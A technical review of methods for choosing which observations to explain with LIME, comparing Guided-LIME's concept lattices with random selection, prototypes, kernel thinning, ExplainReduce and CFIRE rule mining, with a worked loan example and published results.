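| Iris, with noise | 0.307 | 0.311 (0.004) | 0.178 (0.129) | – |
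| Adult, no noise | 0.190 | 0.353 (0.163) | 0.219 (0.029) | 0.344 (0.154) |
| Heart Disease, no noise | 0.681 | 0.546 (0.135) | 0.475 (0.206) | 0.297 (0.384) |
| Iris, no noise | 0.134 | 0.009 (0.125) | 0.406 (0.272) | 0.408 (0.274) |

Guided-LIME is closer in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Adult without noise, where random SP-LIME is much closer. Sangroya and colleagues nevertheless write that Guided-LIME is closer on both measures, with and without noise.

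The maximum error depends on a single bin, which may hold very few predictions. If a bin's only prediction is made with 68% confidence and is wrong, the bin's error is 0.68. One such prediction could account for the forest's maximum error of 0.681 on Heart Disease. On both Heart Disease and Iris without noise, Full-LIME, which explains every observation, imitates the forest worst when judged by maximum error and best when judged by expected error.

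Even a consistent result would be weak evidence of fidelity, because two models can have the same calibration error and quite different outputs. On Iris without noise, the reported expected calibration error is 0.006 for Guided-LIME and 0.038 for the forest. The surrogate is better calibrated than the forest, so it cannot be an exact copy, which would have the same error.

Calibration error also requires a probability for every observation, but the paper does not describe the rule for choosing which explanation supplies it. That rule could affect the results as much as the choice of observations. The paper also does not comment on an odd result for Adult, where adding the artificial features changed the forest's expected error from 0.056 to 0.061 but left Guided-LIME at exactly 0.065 and random SP-LIME at exactly 0.041.

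They also claim that Guided-LIME covers the space of explanations better than SP-LIME. Neither experiment measured coverage of any kind, though feature coverage would have been easy to calculate. When SP-LIME runs on the full data, the best set it could choose covers at least as much as the best set from Guided-LIME's shortlist, because every set on the shortlist is also available in the full data. Guided-LIME could well cover more than SP-LIME run on a random shortlist, as in the loan example.

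Problems like these are common in research on LIME. Knab and colleagues complain, without naming papers, that researchers often choose measures that confirm their claimed contributions.

### Work since 2020

Sangroya and colleagues planned larger experiments with more varied data and deep neural networks, but neither those experiments nor an independent replication seems to have appeared. *Method and System for Explainable Machine Learning* repeats the 2020 results with small discrepancies. It gives the forest's maximum calibration error on Adult with noise as 0.087 instead of 0.187, though Guided-LIME is still closer to that value than random SP-LIME is. It also lists only 3,000 rows for Adult.

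Other researchers have described Guided-LIME without testing it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, mentions it briefly and notes that nobody had yet applied it to text. It also points out that good local explanations do not guarantee a good set of them, so the selection algorithm needs its own validation. Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah's *Comparative Study of XAI Using Formal Concept Lattice and LIME* (2022) compares explanations from a concept lattice with explanations from LIME. Their lattice is an alternative to LIME, as the two class lattices of 2019 were, and does not choose observations for it.

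## Choosing without a concept lattice

A method can reduce the number of explanations either before or after LIME runs. Picking a few observations beforehand and explaining only those saves both computation and reading time. Guided-LIME works this way, so its closest alternatives are simpler ways of picking observations. Other methods run LIME first, then keep the few explanations that best reproduce the black-box model. This saves only reading time, but these methods have more information to use because they can check each explanation against the model's outputs.

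### Random selection

Random selection is the baseline for the other methods. It needs no distances, thresholds or queries, but it often misses small groups. If an unusual group makes up a share p of the observations, the chance that B random picks include at least one member is 1 − (1 − p)^B. With ten picks, the chance is 89% for a group that makes up a fifth of the data but only 10% for a group that makes up a hundredth. It takes 299 picks to have a 95% chance of including a member of the smaller group.

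Choosing observations at random allows estimates with a known margin of error. If a past default has the largest weight in 60 of 100 randomly chosen explanations, it has the largest weight in about 60% of all the explanations, give or take ten points. Halving that margin takes four times as many explanations. A method that selects varied or unusual observations gives no such estimate.

### Medoids and prototypes

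A medoid is the most central member of a cluster. The k-medoids method looks for the set V of k observations that minimizes the total distance from each observation to the nearest member of V:

Σ_i min_{v ∈ V} d(x_i, v).

Finding the best set is NP-hard, as *ECMdd* (2016) notes, so analysts usually rely on an approximate algorithm called PAM. It starts with a reasonable set and swaps members for other observations as long as this lowers the total.

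In the loan table, we can measure the distance between two applications by the number of attributes on which they differ. With k = 2, the lowest total distance is 3. Four pairs achieve it, each combining application 1 or 2 with application 4 or 5. All four pairs have full feature coverage, and one of them is applications 1 and 5, the pair that SP-LIME picked. k-medoids finds these pairs without extracting rules or running LIME.

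A small group gets its own medoid only if it is far enough from everyone else. Ten applicants at a distance of 8 from their nearest medoid add as much to the total distance as 80 applicants at a distance of 1.

Medoids are one kind of prototype, according to the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), which defines prototypes as observations that represent a data set. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed another way to find them, called MMD-critic. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of similarity that is typically 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The method looks for prototypes with a low maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the data. For m prototypes z and n observations x, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives the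 formula

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(z_i, x_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(x_i, x_j).

The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, which rises when they are redundant. The middle term lowers the total when the prototypes resemble many observations. The last term does not depend on which prototypes are chosen. MMD-critic lowers MMD² greedily, adding one prototype at a time.

Suppose that in the loan table, similarity halves with every attribute on which two applications differ. The algorithm starts with application 1 (or its duplicate, application 2), for an MMD² of 0.375. The possible additions give these results:

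| Second prototype | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD² | 0.375 | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.219 |

It therefore adds application 5. Unlike k-medoids, it ranks application 5 above application 4, because 5 has more in common with the rest of the table.

Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated data set. MMD-critic therefore also selects criticisms, which are observations that the prototypes represent poorly. It scores each observation with what *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) calls the witness function:

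f(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes.

A high value means that the prototypes under-represent the data around x. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that MMD-critic also favours criticisms that differ from one another.

With applications 1 and 5 as prototypes, applications 3 and 6 have the highest value, 0.0625 each. Application 6 is the one that Guided-LIME can never choose, because it meets no rule's premise. Only the explanation of application 3 shows what is wrong with the lender's mortgage model, which rejects home owners with high debt. In this example, two criticisms find both cases that the prototypes miss, but they require two more runs of LIME. MMD-critic also uses only the data, as *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points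 out. It finds application 3 because the applicant is unusual, and would miss a model that treats a typical applicant strangely.

In MMD-critic all prototypes count equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, gave each prototype a weight w_j that cannot be negative. Their method maximizes

l(w) = Σ_j w_j μ_j − ½ Σ_{i,j} w_i w_j k(z_i, z_j),

where μ_j is the average similarity of prototype j to the data. This is the same as minimizing a weighted version of MMD². At each step, ProtoDash adds the observation for which l would initially rise fastest and then recalculates all the weights. In the loan table it also chooses applications 1 and 5, with weights of 0.49 and 0.31. The weights tell a reader that application 1 stands for a larger part of the table.

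ProtoDash's weights weaken its guarantee. The greedy step in MMD-critic has the usual 63% guarantee if the kernel meets certain conditions. ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, but its objective is only "weakly submodular", so its guarantee is at most 53% and often lower. Gurumoorthy and colleagues report that in practice it does almost as well as a slower algorithm with a better guarantee. ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another. For example, a lender could use it to pick past applications that resemble this year's.

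The best method depends on the aim. *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) compared k-medoids, MMD-critic and ProtoDash on how well their prototypes represented the data and how diverse they were. k-medoids had the best overall score and represented the data well, while MMD-critic regularly had the most diverse prototypes. In a pilot study with people, Kim and colleagues found their prototypes and criticisms useful for understanding data. Both studies evaluated prototypes as summaries of data, so they don't show that LIME explanations of prototypes describe a model better than those of random observations.

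*Why Should I Choose You?* also suggests a simple way to take the model into account. In its example, a user looks for prototypes among the false positives in a set of text messages labelled as spam or not. A lender could do the same with applicants the model wrongly rejected, then run LIME on the typical mistakes. This requires querying the model once per observation and knowing the true outcomes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes methods that use class labels to choose a fixed number of prototypes so that a nearest-neighbour classifier makes as few errors as possible. If the labels were the black-box model's outputs, the choice would depend on the model.

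### The problem of distance in tables

Medoids and prototypes depend on a measure of distance or similarity, and tables that mix numbers with categories have no obvious one. For example, if debt is measured in dollars, a difference of $1,000 far outweighs a difference in past default, which can be at most 1, but if debt is measured in millions of dollars, the default dominates. Rescaling every column to the same range avoids this but assumes that all columns matter equally.

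In November 2026, this was still an open problem. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that researchers have neglected prototypes for tabular data, and list what stands in the way:

- Standard distances do not capture whether a model treats two observations alike. More elaborate ones for mixed data help only partly.
- Measures of how well prototypes cover the data are at an early stage, and few researchers use them.
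- Methods that perform well often produce too many prototypes for a person to read.
- A prototype is usually a real person's record, so showing it may breach privacy.

For the distance problem, they recommend measuring similarity inside the model, so that two applicants are close if the model processes them in similar ways. They want researchers to develop such measures for neural networks, like those that already exist for ensembles of decision trees. For privacy, they suggest artificial prototypes with mathematical guarantees that nobody can trace them back to an individual.

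The paper contains no new method or experiment, and it is mainly about showing prototypes to people as explanations. But several of the problems also apply to shortlists. For example, Guided-LIME and SP-LIME also show readers real records, and a row with 500 columns is hard to read however well a method has chosen it.

### Kernel thinning

Prototypes are meant for people to look at. Distribution compression has a more technical aim, which is to find a small set of observations whose averages match those of the full data. For a function h, such as the black-box model's output, the error of a set of m observations x̃ is

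|(1/n) Σ h(x_i) − (1/m) Σ h(x̃_j)|.

The MMD is the largest such error over a family of functions that the kernel determines, so a set with a low MMD has nearly correct averages for every function in that family.

The error of a random selection of m observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) presents an algorithm whose error shrinks faster. It repeatedly splits the data into similar halves, then improves one of the resulting small sets by swapping observations. This reduces n observations to √n and keeps the error roughly proportional to 1/√n. If the algorithm selects 100 of 10,000 observations, the error is proportional to 1/100 times a factor that grows slowly with n, compared with 1/10 for 100 random picks. This factor also depends on the number of features and can be large, so a user cannot tell from the theory alone how much they would gain.

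Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) measured the gain in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*. They mostly compressed the reference data that explanation methods use, not the observations to be explained. SHAP, for instance, estimates what the model would do without a feature by replacing the feature's value with values from reference observations and averaging the model's outputs. Each extra reference observation requires more model queries, so users often draw about 100 at random.

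The team proved that the error in this average is at most a constant times the MMD between the full and the compressed data, and proved a similar bound for global explanations that average local ones. They assumed that the feature space has a volume of at most 1, which is true if every feature is scaled to between 0 and 1.

Their main experiment used five tables with between 1,235 and 20,442 validation observations and a neural network for each. They calculated SHAP values and a related measure of global importance, SAGE, with all the data as reference (capped for the largest tables). They repeated the calculation with about √n reference observations, chosen either at random or by kernel thinning, and ran each version 33 times. Kernel thinning reduced the average error by 20% to 45%, and the error varied about half as much between runs. Reducing 20,000 observations to 128 took less than a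 second.

The results were similar for a method that explains neural networks through their gradients. Kernel thinning reduced the error by 35% on handwritten digits, 40% on pictures of clothing and 21% on small colour photographs. Random selection needed two to three times as many observations to match the error of the thinned set. The researchers tested 30 more tables with boosted decision trees and again found improvements.

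Another baseline, k-medoids, often had higher errors than kernel thinning and did not consistently match the distribution of the data better than random selection. This is probably because every medoid counts equally, whether its cluster has ten members or a thousand. So a method can choose good typical cases for a reader and still estimate averages poorly.

The evidence is more limited for choosing which observations to explain. In one variant of the SAGE experiments, Baniecki and colleagues compressed both the reference data and the observations over which SAGE averages. Kernel thinning's average advantage over random selection was smaller in this variant.

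They also tried compression with LIME, which is closest to what Guided-LIME does. They ran LIME on all 25,000 film reviews in a validation set and averaged the absolute weights of each word. Then they checked how closely a subset of about one review in 25 could reproduce these averages. They chose the subset using the language model's internal representation of each text, so the choice depended partly on the model. The small sets lacked many rare words, which made their errors hard to compare, because a set that contained one word with the right weight could score almost perfectly. In their example, the random reviews lacked the important word "superbly" and the compressed ones lacked "disgrace". They left a proper study of this case for later.

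Even an exact average can hide rare behaviour. If a model treats one applicant in 1,000 unusually, leaving that applicant out barely changes most averages. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* similarly notes that small sets with a low MMD are likely to leave some outliers unrepresented. MMD-critic adds criticisms for this reason.

### One local model can fit many observations

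Observations with different features can share an explanation, so a finished set of explanations may contain repetition that the data table does not show. *SLISEMAP* (2022) describes a method that fits a simple local model to every observation and places observations with similar local models close together on a map. For each of seven houses from a table of Boston house prices, the researchers coloured the map by how well each local model predicted that house's price. Some houses fitted only the local models nearby on the map, while others fitted local models from several parts of the map almost equally well.

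Seven houses are not many. The same paper also gives figures for whole data sets, which show that the overlap depends on the explanation method. The researchers counted how many observations an average local model reproduced within a tolerance, set so that a single linear model for all the data would cover 30%:

| Data | LIME | SHAP | SLISEMAP | SLISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14% | 13% | 35% | 46% |
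| Air quality | 9% | 8% | 26% | 35% |
| Spam | 20% | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| Higgs particles | 27% | 24% | 28% | 41% |

SLISE, an earlier method, looks for a local model that fits as many observations as possible, so its high coverage is expected. On all four data sets, LIME explanations covered less on average than the single linear model. LIME fits its surrogate model to perturbed copies of an observation, so the surrogate may not fit real observations well.

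On the Boston and air quality data, LIME explanations had more than twice the average loss of the single linear model on the observations they were supposed to explain. LIME does not require the surrogate to match the model's output at the observation being explained.

### How ExplainReduce picks its proxies

Seppäläinen and colleagues used this overlap to design ExplainReduce, which reduces a large set of explanations to a few, called proxies. It accepts explanations from any method, provided they can predict outputs for other observations. It first computes the loss L_ij of every explanation i on every observation j. This requires one query to the black-box model per observation, and the explanations take little compute to evaluate. The user then sets the number of proxies, k, and chooses one of three objectives.

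**Maximum coverage** looks for the set S of k explanations with the highest within-error coverage C(S, ε). This is the share of observations that at least one explanation in S reproduces within the tolerance ε.

**Minimum loss** looks for the set with the lowest average loss L(S), when each observation gets the explanation that fits it best.

**Balanced** combines the two and maximizes

U(S) = λ · C(S, ε) + (1 − λ) · (L_base − L(S)) / L_base,

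where L_base is the loss of some starting point, such as a single model, and λ sets the relative importance of coverage. The default is λ = 0.5.

The loan example shows how the objectives can conflict. Suppose the explanations have the errors in the following table, which omits explanation 2 because it is the same as explanation 1.

| Explanation | App. 1 | App. 2 | App. 3 | App. 4 | App. 5 | App. 6 |
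|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With ε = 0.1 and k = 2, maximum coverage picks explanations 3 and 4, which cover every application except the last. Minimum loss picks 6 and 4, which cover only half the applications but have a mean error of 0.095, compared with 0.108 for 3 and 4. With L_base = 0.40, the balanced objective also picks 3 and 4. SP-LIME picks 1 and 5, which cover half the applications and have a mean error of 0.12, higher than either of the other pairs.

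All three problems are too large to solve exactly, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy algorithm, as SP-LIME does. Coverage and the reduction in loss both have diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee applies. For minimum loss, it applies to the reduction, not to the loss itself. If the starting loss is 0.50 and the best possible set reaches 0.10, the best reduction is 0.40. The algorithm is guaranteed a reduction of at least 0.25, so the remaining loss could be as high as 0.25, two and a half times the best possible.

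In practice the algorithm did much better on coverage. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with the exact solution on four data sets, choosing five out of 100 LIME explanations. The greedy choice covered 78% to 86% of the observations on average, and the best possible choice covered 80% to 87%. When the goal was to minimize loss, the greedy choice's loss was 1.25 to 2.1 times the lowest possible on the training data. On new observations, the ratio was no more than about 1.2.

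A new observation gets the proxy of the most similar training observation. The experiments measured similarity with Euclidean distance, but the paper recommends choosing a distance that suits the data.

### Five proxies instead of 500

The main experiments covered six regression and six classification tasks. The datasets had 2,059 to 266,421 rows, and their subjects included used cars, air quality, life expectancy, small molecules, spam and customers leaving a phone company. The black-box models were random forests, neural networks, boosted models and a support vector machine. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP, SLISEMAP and related methods, and from SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients around an observation.

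On the data sets shown in the main comparison, about five proxies reproduced the model's outputs for new observations nearly as well as 500 local explanations, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little improvement. The minimum loss and balanced methods had lower losses than maximum coverage, and all three did better than picking explanations at random.

Five explanations can work better for new applicants than the 500 they came from. With the full set, a new applicant gets the explanation of the nearest training applicant, which may fit that one person and hardly anyone else. The proxies are chosen because they fit many observations, so they are more likely to suit a new one.

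On a gas turbine data set, small sets also came close to the full set in coverage and in what the paper calls instability, which measures how well an explanation fits an observation's neighbours. The balanced version covered nearly as much as the version that maximizes coverage directly. The results changed little when the researchers varied λ or set the tolerance anywhere between the 10th and 50th percentiles of the black-box model's training losses.

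In two case studies, the proxies were also meaningful. The researchers created a data set with four clusters, each following its own linear formula, and ExplainReduce recovered formulas close to the real ones. They also applied it to a random forest that classified sprays of particles from simulated collisions as coming from a quark or a gluon. Four proxies agreed with known physics, such as wider sprays being more likely to come from gluons.

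The team compared the balanced version with three other ways of summarizing explanations:

- the submodular pick from SP-LIME
- GLocalX, which merges local rules into global ones
- an integer-programming method by Li, Cummings and Mintz, which looks for the best set exactly.

ExplainReduce matched or beat the other methods on nearly every data set, though GLocalX was slightly ahead on a data set of telescope signals. ExplainReduce and the submodular pick took seconds, while the other two methods took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

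This is stronger evidence than exists for Guided-LIME, because it covers more data sets and directly measures how far the explanations are from the model's outputs. But ExplainReduce chooses explanations by their losses, so a comparison based on losses favours it over SP-LIME, which selects for a variety of features. The experiments also did not involve users, and five linear models may imitate a neural network well without helping a loan officer notice that it relies on something irrelevant. On the census data, a single linear model had a lower loss on new observations than even the full sets, so it is doubtful whether local explanations were worth using for prediction. The argument for using them there is that the linear model covered only about 60% of the observations.

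ExplainReduce can save computation too, because it doesn't need an explanation for every observation. The researchers limited it to explanations of randomly chosen observations, found that performance levelled off quickly as the number grew, and settled on 500. With LIME, a table of 10,000 rows then takes 2.5 million queries instead of 50 million. Other methods that start from finished explanations can need more of them. *CFIRE* (2025), for example, builds rules from the features that explanations share and runs the explainer on every observation it receives.

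### Comparison with a lattice

The methods need different things in order to choose:

| Method | Explanations needed first | Model outputs | Distance or kernel | Yes-or-no attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | none | no | no | no |
| k-medoids | none | no | yes | no |
| MMD-critic, ProtoDash, kernel thinning | none | no | yes | no |
| Guided-LIME | none | no | no | yes |
| ExplainReduce | about 500 | yes | only for new observations | no |

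Guided-LIME doesn't need a distance between observations, but it does need thresholds, and these are not clearly easier to choose. To use k-medoids, someone must decide how much debt is equivalent to a past default. A lattice instead requires a decision about how much debt counts as high, and two applicants just above and just below that threshold then look as different as two at opposite extremes. A lattice needs fewer arbitrary decisions when the table consists of categories and yes-or-no answers, while a distance loses less information when the table consists of measurements.

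A lattice also provides a readable reason for each choice. Guided-LIME can choose application 5 as an example of the rule that applicants with past defaults have high debt, whereas the only reason k-medoids provides is that application 5 is close to some others. ExplainReduce can list the observations that each proxy reproduces, which shows readers where an explanation applies.

Any method that uses only the data can miss behaviour peculiar to the model. With the mortgage model, k-medoids and MMD-critic's prototypes lead to the same useless pair of explanations as Guided-LIME, in which every weight is zero. ExplainReduce would do better. An explanation that always predicts acceptance covers five of the six applications, and only explanation 3 can reproduce the one rejection. If explanation 3 fits its own application, maximum coverage will add it next.

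In a large table, ExplainReduce can also miss rare behaviour. If it starts from 500 random observations, a group that makes up one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of being left out entirely. Even if one member is included, covering that person raises coverage by only 0.2 percentage points, so the algorithm will usually choose an explanation that fits more people. Minimum loss is more sensitive to such cases when errors can be very large, because one prediction that is wrong by $100,000 may add more to the total than hundreds of small errors. Guided-LIME is no better at finding rare behaviour, since it tends to select observations that follow common rules.

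With ExplainReduce, unlike the other methods, anyone who has the model's outputs can list the observations for which no proxy matches the model's output within the tolerance, and run LIME on some of them. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest a similar check for finding outliers. The list plays the same role as MMD-critic's criticisms, but it is based on where the proxies fail rather than on which observations are unusual in the data.

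The two kinds of method can also be combined. A lattice, k-medoids or kernel thinning could choose the 500 observations that LIME explains, and ExplainReduce could then pick five of those explanations. Seppäläinen and colleagues tried only random selection for the first step, and it already worked well, so other methods may improve on it only slightly.

None of these studies compares its method with Guided-LIME. MMD-critic and ProtoDash predate it, and neither Baniecki and colleagues nor Seppäläinen and colleagues used it as a baseline. Sangroya and colleagues compared Guided-LIME only with random candidates and with LIME on all the data. So there is no direct evidence that a lattice yields better observations than k-medoids, which is available in standard software and takes a few lines of code.

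## Rules built from the features that explanations share

Guided-LIME makes the same shortlist for every model trained on a table, because its lattice describes only the applicants. Formal concept analysis can take the model into account if its table is built from explanations instead. Each row is still an observation, but a cross now means that the explanation of that observation gives the feature a large weight. The model seems to treat observations with the same crosses alike and for the same reasons, so one rule may explain a whole group.

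### The loan table rebuilt from LIME weights

In the loan example, suppose we keep every feature with a LIME weight of at least 0.25:

| Application | a: steady job | b: owns home | c: past default | d: high debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | × | | |
| 2 | × | × | | |
| 3 | × | × | | × |
| 4 | | | × | |
| 5 | | | × | |
| 6 | × | | | |

This table has six formal concepts, compared with nine for the raw data. Both lattices contain the empty set and the set of all four attributes. The other closed sets have these extents:

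| Closed set | In the raw data | In the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| ab | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| abd | 3 | 3 |
| c | not closed | 4, 5 |
| d | 3, 4, 5 | not closed |
| ad | 3, 5 | not closed |
| cd | 4, 5 | not closed |
| acd | 5 | not closed |

In the raw data, c is not closed because both applicants with a past default also have high debt. In the explanations, c is closed because LIME gave the default a weight of 0.72 in both cases and the debt only 0.14 and 0.20. An analyst who saw only the raw rule c → d might think debt was part of the reason for these rejections. The sets a and c also now divide all six applications between them, including application 6, which Guided-LIME can never choose.

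The new table changes with the model. For the lender's mortgage model, which rejects only home owners with high debt, the table would have crosses only in row 3, under b and d.

It also depends on the cut-off, which is as arbitrary as the threshold for "high debt". Raising the cut-off to 0.28 removes home ownership from the table, and lowering it to 0.20 adds high debt to application 5. Home ownership has a weight of 0.27, so a second run of LIME with fresh random copies could also put it below the cut-off.

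### How CFIRE works

CFIRE, short for "closed frequent itemset rules from explanations", turns such a table into a set of rules for each class. Müller, Toborek, Horváth and Bauckhage published it in 2025. The method has five steps.

1. Query the black-box model on a set X of observations and separate them by predicted class.
2. Run a local explainer, such as LIME or SHAP, on each observation and keep the features it marks as important.
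3. Within each class, find the closed frequent itemsets, meaning the closed sets of features that enough of the explanations contain.
4. For each itemset, train a decision tree to separate the observations whose explanations contain it from all the others, including others of the same class. The result is a candidate rule that gives each numeric feature a lower and an upper limit.
5. Within each class, select rules greedily. Each choice is the rule that applies to the most observations of the class that no earlier choice covers.

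The rules for each class are combined in disjunctive normal form, so an observation belongs to the class if it meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

Suppose the lender's model rejects applications 4 and 5 and accepts the rest. Among the four acceptances, a appears in all the explanations, ab in three and abd in one. Among the two rejections, c appears in both. With a minimum support of one half, the itemsets a, ab and c remain. The rule "steady job → accept" applies to all four accepted applicants, so the greedy step does not add a second rule about home owners. The rule "past default → reject" covers the two rejections. These two rules describe how the model treats all six applicants, although application 5 meets the conditions of both.

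CFIRE measures support within each class, so it can keep patterns that are common in a small class but rare overall. The mortgage model rejects one applicant in six, so the itemset bd has a support of only 1/6 in the whole table but 1 in the rejected class. CFIRE can still miss patterns that are rare within a large class. Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, point out that CFIRE may leave an observation unexplained if its features do not form a frequent pattern, even when the analyst reruns the mining with that observation included.

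### Results on 700 neural networks

Two models with the same accuracy can behave differently, so a method that works on one network may not work on another. The CFIRE experiments therefore used 50 small neural networks for each of 14 tasks. CFIRE built rules for each network using three local explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs) and integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the observation. The set X contained between 36 and 1,974 observations, depending on the task.

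Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report the results on held-out observations in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*. They measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rules' assignments to a class that match the network's, and recall is the share of the network's assignments to that class that the rules reproduce. A perfect F1 score is 1. Each cell in the table below gives the F1 score, the number of rules and the share of observations that satisfy rules for more than one class. The last row is a simple average over all 14 tasks.

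| Task | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (breast-w) | 0.97; 15.8; 20% | 0.95; 10.2; 17% | 0.91; 2.9; 15% |
| Dry beans | 0.92; 37.1; 36% | 0.89; 36.3; 42% | 0.92; 27.2; 29% |
| Home-equity credit | 0.87; 23.3; 79% | 0.87; 8.4; 30% | 0.85; 10.5; 29% |
| Ionosphere | 0.74; 2.4; 88% | 0.86; 4.4; 32% | 0.74; 4.6; 15% |
| Wine | 0.66; 4.1; 7% | 0.70; 5.2; 2% | 0.39; 5.3; 10% |
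| AutoUniv | 0.43; 22.7; 59% | 0.41; 24.4; 46% | 0.44; 20.1; 38% |
| **Average of all 14** | **0.79; 15.6; 37%** | **0.79; 12.7; 23%** | **0.75; 10.7; 23%** |

Ten to 16 rules are few enough to read, and on most tasks they imitate the networks fairly well. CFIRE may have done poorly on wine because it had only 36 observations from which to build rules. On AutoUniv the networks were right only 41% of the time, and their behaviour may have been too irregular for a few rules to capture.

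No explainer was best on every task, but KernelSHAP had the highest F1 score, or tied for it, on eight of the 14. On the wine task, rules from LIME scored 0.70 and rules from integrated gradients 0.39. An analyst can try several explainers and compare the resulting rules with the model's outputs on held-out observations, without needing true labels. Choosing the best explainer for each task would raise the average score only from 0.79 to 0.81, so the main benefit of trying several is avoiding an occasional bad result.

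A similar method gives a clearer idea of how much merging explanations can reduce the number of rules. Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, mined frequent itemsets from explanations and compared their method, CEGA, with anchors and GLocalX on 20 two-class tables, using boosted decision trees as the black-box models. On average, anchors needed 147 different rules and agreed with the model on 91% of test observations. CEGA, which started from the same anchors, needed 7.5 rules and agreed on 89%. GLocalX needed 27 and agreed on 71%. With LIME as the explainer, CEGA needed 26 rules on average and usually agreed with the model less often.

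CEGA's rules are harder to read than their number suggests. They run from the class to the conditions. For the German credit data, the rule "bad credit → credit history: all paid" has a confidence of 95%, and another rule links bad credit to a different credit history with a confidence of 100%. Confidence here measures how consistently a feature counts towards a class. This is because CEGA makes one itemset per class for each observation, and if the absence of a feature counts towards one class, it records the feature itself under the other. The two percentages can't both be shares of the applicants with bad credit, since each applicant has only one credit history. To predict an output, CEGA combines the rules with a naive Bayes classifier, a calculation that few readers could do in their heads.

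### When rules of different classes apply

CFIRE selects the rules for each class separately, so an observation can match one rule for acceptance and another for rejection. CFIRE then uses the rule with the higher accuracy on X. Here we take accuracy to mean the share of matching observations that a rule classifies correctly. In the loan example, "steady job → accept" is right for four of the five applicants it matches, and "past default → reject" is right for both applicants it matches. Application 5 matches both rules, so CFIRE correctly predicts a rejection.

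The prediction may be right, but an applicant who reads both rules won't know which one to believe. Müller, Schneider and colleagues define the ambiguity of a set of rules E as

Amb(E; X) = (number of observations in X that meet rules of more than one class) / |X|.

For the two loan rules, it is 1/6. It can be much higher in practice, even when fidelity is good. On the home-equity data, the rules from KernelSHAP and from LIME both had an F1 score of 0.87, but 79% of observations met rules of both classes with KernelSHAP, compared with 30% with LIME.

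The remedy proposed in January 2026 deletes rules that are seldom used. For each rule, the pruning algorithm counts its wins, which are the observations in X for which CFIRE would use that rule. It deletes the rules with no wins, then those with at most one win, then two, and so on. It stops before the rule set's accuracy on X falls by more than a tolerance θ from its starting value.

Suppose CFIRE had also produced the rule "high debt → reject". This rule matches applications 3, 4 and 5 and is right for two of them. It never determines a prediction, because "steady job → accept" overrides it on application 3 and "past default → reject" overrides it on 4 and 5. With this rule in the set, applications 3 and 5 are ambiguous. Deleting it lowers the ambiguity from 1/3 to 1/6 and changes no prediction.

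Müller, Schneider and colleagues pruned all 2,100 sets of rules, one for each combination of network and explainer. The average changes, relative to the original values, were:

| Tolerance | Measure | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | Number of rules | −15.5% | −7.6% | −4.6% |
| | Ambiguity | −20.6% | −9.0% | −5.4% |
| | F1 on held-out data | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.05% |
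| θ = 0.05 | Number of rules | −45.4% | −36.6% | −31.1% |
| | Ambiguity | −47.0% | −31.7% | −32.3% |
| | F1 on held-out data | −0.04% | −0.06% | −0.09% |

At a tolerance of 5%, pruning removed between a third and nearly half of the rules and barely lowered the F1 score on held-out observations. The F1 score on X fell much more, by about 1.5%, which suggests that many of the deleted rules fitted peculiarities of X and would have helped little with new cases.

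The effect on ambiguity varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points at this tolerance. On home-equity credit, ambiguity often fell by more than half. It changed little on the smallest tables, and on AutoUniv between 30% and 50% of observations were still ambiguous after pruning. The published pseudocode continues only while accuracy is strictly above the limit. With θ = 0, it would stop before deleting anything, so the condition should presumably be that accuracy is at least the limit.

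CoBoT, the algorithm in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, prevents some of the overlap from the start. It groups observations that have exactly the same set of important features, and an analyst can limit that set to k features. Within each group, it draws a box of value ranges around each observation and merges neighbouring boxes of the same class, unless the merged box would overlap another. If a new observation contradicts a box, CoBoT breaks up and rebuilds only that box, whereas CFIRE has to repeat the mining. CoBoT also keeps rare patterns, but this can require many boxes. In one test on dry beans with k = 6, it ended with 588 boxes, 283 of which contained a single observation.

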